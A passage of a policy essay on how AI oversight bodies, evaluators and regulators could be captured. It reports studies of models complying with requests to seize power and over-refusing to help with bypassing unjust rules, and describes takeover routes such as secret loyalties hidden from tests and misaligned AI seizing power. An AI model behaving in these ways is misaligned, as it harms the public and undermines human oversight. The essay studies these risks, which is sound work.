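
In July the two sponsors and four colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to undergo regular assessments by licensed private evaluators and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Talks on a bipartisan bill in the Senate had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

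Two stronger proposals and a revised FRONTIER Act were under discussion by 4 December. The details here come from Hashim and colleagues, except those of the fourth proposal, a draft that Anthropic circulated.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan has revised it; Obernolte has not joined the new version | Private evaluators | Block dangerous models, but not set binding safety standards |
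| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, has introduced it | Private evaluators | Refuse a licence, without which a developer cannot release a model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican | Government staff inside the companies | Set standards, block models and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Anthropic's draft | The company has promised revisions | Private evaluators who certify themselves | Ask a federal court to block a model |

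Congress has passed none of these bills. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a new Congress with Democratic majorities.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It is the only one that deals directly with AI systems that help build their successors. CAISI could require developers to keep "meaningful human oversight" of that work, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues mainly object that most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force, though the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

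A stronger regulator is also more valuable to capture. If a commerce secretary could set the pace of each company's research, a president would need only a cooperative secretary to hold back one company and let a rival go ahead.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so if the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the federal rules, states such as California and Illinois could still enforce their own. The June draft and the July version of FRONTIER, by contrast, would have displaced many state rules on advanced AI.

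### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has proposed a different arrangement in a confidential draft bill that it had been showing to members of Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

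Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

To block the model, the department would then have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists further objections. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The department could never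 set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. State legislatures and state courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risks.

There is a serious argument for involving a court. The executive branch had already acted against Anthropic, and Hashim reads the draft as the company's attempt to protect itself. Federal judges have life tenure, so a president cannot replace the judge who hears a case. Hungary's opposition parties, by contrast, had no court to turn to when the audit office penalised them.

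But this argument supports a right of appeal, and perhaps a quick hearing before or just after an order. It does not justify having judges look at only one side of the harm or letting evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would make it harder for a government to abuse the regulator, but partly by leaving the regulator with very little power.

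An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". After the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs described the wording on state laws as "not precise enough". Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on company security and ways of handling automated AI research, which the July version of FRONTIER lacked.

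### Evaluators whom developers choose

Most of these proposals depend on private evaluators, which American policy papers call independent verification organisations. In theory, these organisations are licensed and employ experts to check whether an AI system meets criteria that somebody else has set. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now largely decide who tests their models, what the tests cover, who pays and which results the public sees. Some developers have limited evaluators' access to information about a model or given them very little time.

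A developer can replace such an evaluator the next year, so it does not need to put an ally in charge of it. The evaluators know this, and it may affect their findings even if no one threatens them.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. This could solve the problem of access, and it might let evaluators notice things that no outside test would show. It does less for their independence, because the companies can withdraw this access. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations and so have a stake in how legislators write the rules, report that disputes have already begun over what these evaluators may publish. Their account of the companies' control is nonetheless consistent with the arrangements being voluntary.

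Some US states have begun to write such rules:

- Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.
- California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency will approve evaluators, but no company has to use one.
- Connecticut has started a pilot in which the state can select up to five evaluators to test systems against standards that the state sets.

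Connecticut's scheme gives developers the least say in choosing evaluators. But the state makes few appointments, so a governor who wanted lenient evaluators would need to find only five.

### Few bodies built for the job

The United States has unusual power over AI because so many leading developers are based there. Schwab and colleagues studied how twenty other jurisdictions, including the EU as a whole, govern general-purpose AI. All twenty are influential in the use or regulation of AI, but none hosts a frontier developer. The researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and proposals for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded each relevant provision, as well as where they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had none. Local experts helped check the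 findings, which are current as of 30 July 2026.

In a survey of twenty jurisdictions, four in five of the bodies responsible for governing general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. Almost every body that evaluates models lacked the power to act on what it found. Sixteen of the jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas surveyed, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. None of the surveyed jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

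A data protection authority that predates general-purpose AI may have a statute, experienced staff and secure funding, all of which a new institute may lack. Its weakness is more likely to be limited reach. Schwab and colleagues found that existing bodies mostly regulate the companies that use AI, because their older laws cover those companies, and that the companies that build the models largely escape regulation. The study is a working paper with data still under revision, and it counts provisions without measuring how well they are enforced.

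The finding about evaluators matters more for capture. Bodies that cannot act on their own results are probably safe from a hostile takeover, because a government can ignore those results and so has little need to capture the body.

### An international agency

An international agency would at least prevent any one government from appointing its leaders alone. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes one of the more detailed designs, an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would be certified if its own rules and enforcement met international standards. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries inputs such as advanced chips.

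The organisation would therefore not compel developers directly. Enforcement would depend on members' trade laws, which any member could stop applying. Members would presumably also choose its leaders and fund it, as they do in similar agencies. A large member could withhold its contribution, as Russia did at the Council of Europe, or leave, as Venezuela left the American Convention on Human Rights. The risk is greater for an AI agency because the United States and China build most of the leading models. If either left, the agency could no longer monitor many of them.

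Researchers at Chatham House, a British policy institute, doubt that governments will get that far soon. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, the researchers argue that private companies hold the information about what models can do, and that rivalry between the great powers rules out binding commitments. They expect this to change only after a cross-border AI crisis.

### Where an order would be enough

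The table shows how the techniques that governments used against courts and watchdogs could be used against each AI body. "Order" means that an executive could act alone, "budget" means that a vote on money would be enough, and "law" means that a legislature would have to act. "Developer" means that the company under scrutiny could use the technique without breaking any general duty to cooperate. "Illegal" means that a developer would break the law by using it.

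| Body | Changing members | Changing rules | Cutting money | Withholding access | Ignoring findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI today | Order | Order | Order or budget | Developer | Developer |
| Super Intelligence Force | Order | Order | Order | Developer, at the risk of export controls | Developer, at the same risk |
| UK AI Security Institute | Order | Order | Order or budget | Developer | Developer |
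| EU AI Office | Order, by the Commission | Law | Budget | Illegal | Order, if the Commission chooses not to enforce |
| Commerce Department regulator in the three bills | Order | Law for its powers, order for many details | Budget | Illegal | Order, if the secretary chooses not to act |
| An independent US commission with power over developers | Order, since *Slaughter* | Law | Budget | Illegal | Illegal, if the commission has issued an order |
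| Evaluators in Anthropic's draft | Developer, by hiring others | Law | Developer | Illegal to refuse an assessment | Order, if the department does not go to court |
| Private evaluators today | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| A future international agency | Vote of member states | New treaty terms | Any large member | Any member | Any member |

Changing the members is the easiest technique to use against nearly all of these bodies, although it was one of the slowest against courts. Fidesz needed almost three years to win a majority on Hungary's constitutional court, but a US president could replace the commerce secretary with an acting one in a day.

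A new statute would help CAISI most by setting its role in law, so that the role no longer depended on an order, and by barring developers from turning its evaluators away. It would protect CAISI's funding less, because legislators usually vote on spending every year. Hungary's Fiscal Council had a statute and still lost its funding.

The three bills also rely on an official being willing to act on an evaluator's report. A commerce secretary could read that a model is dangerous and choose not to block it, without firing the evaluators or changing the law. Unless the report becomes public, people outside the department may never know there was a decision to make. Hungary's chief prosecutor had the same advantage, because cases he did not bring were hard for outsiders to see.

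## How far the comparison with AI oversight carries, and which designs might hold

An AI oversight body differs from a constitutional court in who might want to capture it, what evidence it needs and how fast it has to work. Most of these differences make the AI body more vulnerable.

### Companies and governments as captors

In Hungary, Poland and Venezuela, the governing party captured the institutions meant to check it. An AI oversight body also has to withstand pressure from the companies it examines, and those companies and the government may want the same thing from it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that governments regulate AI companies they also depend on for their own operations, and sometimes for investments and taxes. This dependence gives a ministry that uses a model every day a reason to hope that nobody finds the model unsafe.

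Companies and governments can also come into conflict. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic resisted, and the government named it a supply chain risk, a label traditionally reserved for foreign adversaries. The company sued, as *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) recounts. Such a conflict may help an overseer, because each side has a motive to expose the other's attempts to pressure it. But other developers will also have noticed what can happen to a company that resists.

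### Access, public standing and expertise

Poland's Tribunal could review the law of December 2015 even though the government boycotted the hearing, because the law was public. Evaluators cannot examine an AI model just by reading a public document. Kalkar and colleagues list what an evaluator may need, including training data, test records and interviews with staff, much of which only the developer can provide. They propose letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information. An arbitrator with binding powers would settle disputes over access.

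Hungary's first Fiscal Council is therefore a closer parallel than any court. It too depended on data from the people it was checking.

The Fiscal Council was also young, like most AI oversight bodies, and protests did not save it. Courts have had decades to become familiar to the public, and Israelis went on strike to defend theirs. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the idea of independent AI evaluators, but approving of an idea takes much less commitment than going on strike to defend an agency.

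Expertise is a bigger problem. A constitutional judge knows the law at least as well as the government's lawyers do, but AI regulators often know less than the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how this leads to capture. Officials who recognise that they don't understand the technology ask for help from those who do, mainly the dominant companies, which have an interest in the answer. Agencies also hire from the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that none of this requires corruption, because regulators find it hard not to defer to people who know more.

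Outside evaluators have the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of leading developers. Many share friends, professional networks and views about which risks matter, so they may overlook the same things. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company if they or their close relatives own shares in it, and would stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a waiting period before an evaluator can go to work for a developer, but they concede that the people able to do evaluations have often worked for a developer already or will later.

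These arguments mostly extend research on other industries to AI, so they are better evidence that capture is likely than that it has happened.

### Pace

Fidesz took almost three years to win a majority on Hungary's constitutional court. Law and Justice took fourteen months to gain control of Poland's, and El Salvador's assembly replaced its constitutional judges in one night. Leading AI developers now release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. At that rate, there would be about seventeen releases during a takeover as long as Hungary's and seven during one as long as Poland's.

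Protections that work by delay, such as staggered terms, are therefore less useful for AI oversight. A year's delay still keeps a hostile majority out, but developers may make several important decisions in that time.

An AI oversight body can also become ineffective through delay, without anyone attacking it. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal took 21 months on average to reach judgment. An AI regulator that slow would be ruling on a model about ten releases old. Even a developer with full access to its own systems can be slow to understand a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

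They propose that developers publish two figures for each new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope the team had set beforehand. They accept that checking need not be faster than building. The figures are meant to reveal "review debt", which accumulates when a developer starts on the next generation before anyone has resolved serious questions about the last one.

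### Officials who can refuse

Capturing a guardian body does not give a government control of everyone who works under it. Polish judges applied rulings that their government had refused to publish, and Venezuelan poll workers gave the opposition results sheets showing that the official count was false. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that AI could remove this limit.

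Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can seize or keep power alone. A leader needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and must plan for the risk that any of them may refuse. If AI systems can do these jobs, the leader needs far fewer people. The report describes three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could openly make AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could build a secret loyalty into the systems that tests do not detect. Or a small group could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines systems that companies use internally, likewise warns that such access could undermine the safeguards that have protected mature democracies.

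*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) describes a less dramatic version. A government that wants to turn a regulator against its opponents normally has to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively and give consistent reasons. Some will refuse, and others will talk to journalists. If the regulator has come to rely on a language model to review cases, the government can process them in bulk and reword each decision until it passes review.

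One objection is that AI systems could refuse too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

Tests suggest that current models are unreliable at this. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 American and Chinese models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. The models refused 23.6% of the requests in which the user would gain power at someone else's expense, and 41.3% of those in which a whole society would lose it. Across all the power-related requests, individual models' refusal rates ranged from 1% to 35%. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning,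 and the requests named no illegal method, so the models might refuse more often if asked to do something plainly unlawful.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested the opposite situation, where users wanted help getting around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or deserved an exception. Models refused 75.4% of the time, often after discussing why the rule might not deserve obedience. The two studies used different requests, so their figures are not directly comparable. But the models tended to go along with power grabs and uphold illegitimate rules, which is the reverse of what a good official would do.

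A model's rules are also easy to change. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to amend, which is reasonable for an early draft. But this lets the company rewrite the rule meant to restrain it, as a simple majority in parliament can rewrite an ordinary statute. Lawfare objects to the word "constitution" because the document does not set out to limit the ruler's power. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* adds that the document excludes contexts such as military deployment, where a refusal could matter most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control, including disobedience, with helping to prevent nuclear war, and asks whether military AI systems would leave room for the same kind of disobedience.

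*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) objects instead that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty. It argues that a state cannot be sure of controlling an AI agent, because it cannot jail or frighten one, and that automation would leave many citizens out of work and angry. But a ruler mostly needs obedience, and one who no longer needs people's work has less to fear from a strike.

A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone using AI to seize power has to trust it, which would make it easy for a misaligned system with its own aims to take power instead. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it does not help the public much, since no working oversight body would be left whether the plotter or the AI took power.

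Someone has to carry out an order to halt a model, so a law could require that named people, rather than software, control the decisive steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which a named person would answer for every consequential decision and someone who does not report to the chief executive could halt certain actions.

### Who can remove a member, and who pays

Rosenbacke and colleagues test a body's independence by asking who can remove its members and who pays them. They apply this test to a proposed body of five to seven people. It would judge whether developers have given adequate public answers about who can stop a system, who outside the company checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. Their pay would come from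 a common fund, and no contributor could provide more than 20% of it.

This would prevent a developer or a minister from dismissing a critic directly, but a hostile majority on the body could still expel its opponents one by one. If a hostile group held four of seven seats, it would have the votes to remove any of the other three members, since removal takes a majority of the remaining six. In Warsaw in 2026, judges on one side of a divided court suspended the head of the other side. Requiring five of the six votes, or the consent of an outside court, would make such removals harder.

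The proposal also lists the fields that members should come from but doesn't say who would appoint them. In the constitutional cases, governments often changed the rule on who makes appointments first. The proposed terms last only three years, so whoever controlled the appointments could replace every member in that time.

The proposal also includes a supervisor inside each developer who could halt a training run or a release. The arrangement would begin as a contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer could withdraw from it when the stakes were highest. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may have a stake in the idea. Their two questions are still useful because anyone can answer them from public documents.

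### Nominations from rival institutions

Colombia splits nominations for its constitutional court among three institutions. A legislature could similarly split nominations to an AI commission among the executive, the opposition and the states. Developers should not nominate anyone, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would also give them no seats.

The nominators need to be real rivals, unlike those on India's panel for choosing election commissioners, where the government can always outvote the opposition. The law also needs a better rule for deadlocks than those in Venezuela, Israel and Hungary. Drawing lots among the rivals' candidates would favour no side, but a side whose candidate was sure to lose a vote might then cause a deadlock on purpose.

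### Money outside the yearly budget

The governing parties in Poland and Hungary used the yearly budget against bodies that checked them. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying AI evaluators from a compulsory fee on developers instead. One organisation would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, assign evaluators to developers and pay them regardless of their findings. The proposal is modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors, which is funded by fees that companies must pay by law.

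Voluntary funding is a weaker safeguard, even when the donor cannot take the money back. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to it.

The 20% cap that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose limits the damage one angry contributor can do, but it also means the fund needs at least five contributors. If one of five equal contributors leaves and the other four keep paying the same amounts, each will supply 25% of the total and break the cap. New contributors or a reserve would have to fill the gap. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require two years' money in advance, which covers half of a hostile government's four-year term.

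A compulsory fee protects a body from the annual budget vote but not from repeal of the law that created the fee.

### Publication, and rules that insiders can learn

An AI oversight body should publish its own findings so that no government can withhold them, as Poland's government did with court rulings. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the developer see a judgement before publication and that its reply appear unedited alongside the judgement.

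Some details, such as security weaknesses, have to stay secret. Kalkar and colleagues suggest several levels of disclosure. The developer and the organisation that licenses evaluators would get the full report, and regulators or courts would see it when the developer had to fix something. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limits. The results sheets from Venezuela's election were hard to suppress because rival parties left the polling stations with copies. Full reports could be similarly hard to suppress if they went at once to a wider group of recipients who do not answer to each other, such as the regulator, cleared opposition legislators and a state attorney general.

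Publishing the rules as well as the results has a drawback, which Peterson examines in a formal model. An agency sets stable criteria for what passes so that automated decisions can be reviewed. A later government inherits those criteria and can try different versions of a harmful measure until one passes. The model concerns governments that use AI in their own administration, but the same reasoning applies to a regulator of AI developers.

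If each attempt has a small chance q of passing and lasting long enough to do harm, and the government can make M attempts at each of N decision points, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^(MN)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (q), the chance that at least one succeeds is 87% with twenty attempts at each of ten points, and 18% with two attempts at each. The formula treats attempts as independent, but Peterson notes that the risk may be greater if a trick that works in one agency also works in others.

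In the model, the first rules do most to deter open abuse. Later ones deter less and make the boundary easier to learn, so more standardisation can eventually raise the total risk. Peterson would limit how many versions officials can submit, separate the people who evaluate a measure from those who carry it out, and make harmful decisions quick to reverse.

This conflicts with proposals by Rosenbacke and colleagues and by Kalkar and colleagues to fix the terms of an AI review in advance so that nobody can change the pass mark afterwards. A regulator could largely address both concerns by publishing the standard and the results, keeping the individual test questions secret, and limiting how often a developer may retake a test.

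### More than one evaluator, in more than one country

A country usually has one constitutional court, but a regulator can send several evaluators to the same model. Having several helps only if the developer cannot choose among them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get a top rating from one credit rating agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the fund administrator rotate assignments or hold a competition judged on more than price.

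If three evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a danger, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. If they trained together and use the same tests, the figure could be close to 30%. The regulator should therefore look for evaluators with different backgrounds.

Foreign bodies add independence that domestic ones cannot, because a US president can replace the head of CAISI but not the staff of the EU AI Office or the British institute. But Europe's courts took between four weeks and ten years to respond to attacks on judges in Hungary and Poland, and their rulings were not always obeyed. Foreign AI bodies would be more useful if they tested models before release, at the same time as the domestic regulator. They would still need access, which the EU can demand by law and Britain has to request.

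### Seven seats and a hostile government

Suppose a country creates an AI commission of seven members who serve seven-year terms, with one seat falling vacant each year. A hostile government then takes office for four years. It has no allies on the commission and cannot dismiss anyone, but it fills every vacancy alone. After *Slaughter*, members of a US commission with power over developers would probably lack this protection from dismissal.

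If the first vacancy comes after six months, the government fills seats in months 6, 18, 30 and 42. The fourth appointment gives it a majority only six months before its term ends. At one release every two months, about twenty models would have come out before it gained that majority.

The captured majority lasts four years, and for three and a half of those it constrains the next government. The next three seats to fall vacant belong to the remaining independent members, so the next government can replace only them until the first of the hostile government's appointees leaves in month 90.

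Longer terms for members would prevent a government from appointing a majority in a single term of office. With ten-year terms, a seat opens about every 17 months, and the fourth vacancy always comes after the government has left office. But a government that won a second election would still get its majority, and its appointees would stay longer.

All this assumes that the number of seats is fixed. If the government can add seats by ordinary law, the formula for court packing gives the number it needs:

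| When the government acts | Vacancies already filled | Seats it must add | Its share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 0 | 8 | 8 of 15 |
| Month 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 of 13 |
| Month 18 | 2 | 4 | 6 of 11 |
| Month 30 | 3 | 2 | 5 of 9 |
| Month 42 | 4 | 0 | 4 of 7 |

The protection then lasts only as long as it takes to pass a bill, rather than three and a half years. The number of seats therefore needs to be set in a law that the governing party cannot change alone.

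A supermajority voting rule also makes it easier to keep the commission from acting. If halting a model takes five of the seven votes, three friendly members can prevent a halt, and the government has three by month 30.

### The case against strong insulation

Every protection in the example would also protect a bad commission. Voters could not remove members who misjudged the technology or blocked useful products, and if developers captured the commission, a government elected to reform it would have to wait years. Hungary's rules protected a chief prosecutor with Fidesz ties in this way. Chief Justice Roberts's argument in *Slaughter*, that voters need to know whom to blame, applies here.

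*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that groups other than developers might also capture a central AI regulator. AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies, and they could press the regulator to restrict AI that competes with them. The framework therefore prefers private governance. But private evaluators can also be captured, especially when the developers they examine can choose and pay them.

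A partial reply is to insulate the people who find facts more strongly than the people who decide what to do about them. Kalkar and colleagues treat an evaluator's findings as evidence, which regulators and courts then act on. Voters could still punish a minister who ignored a warning, if the warning was public. But a minister may accept that punishment, or may expect the danger to appear only after the next election.

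Insulated bodies can also have limits that do not depend on the government's goodwill. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a quick right of appeal, emergency stops that expire unless an independent body extends them, and a review of the supervisor's decisions not to act. Such a review is unusual and valuable because a captured regulator is more likely to do harm by failing to act. Khaitan's kind of accountability is to those who want the rule a body protects to be upheld. It could mean giving the opposition the right to question the commission's members in public and demand written reasons from the commission.

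None of this fully answers the objection, because if a good government can correct a captured commission within a year, a bad government can use the same procedure to capture a sound one.

### A still higher guardian

A second body created to watch the commission could also be captured, because someone has to appoint and fund it too. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that there is "no last checker, only the next one". If the second body can overrule the commission or choose its members, it becomes the better target. Venezuela's government gained control of the election council this way, through the Supreme Tribunal.

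If three separate bodies work side by side and any one of them can halt a release, a developer that wants to release a dangerous model has to capture all three, but a government that wants to ruin a company it dislikes needs to capture only one. If two of the three must agree to halt a release, both the developer and the government would have to capture two.

Even then, the three bodies need separate appointers, funding and sources of evidence. If the same minister appoints all their heads, or they all rely on one developer's account of its own model, capturing two takes little more work than capturing one.
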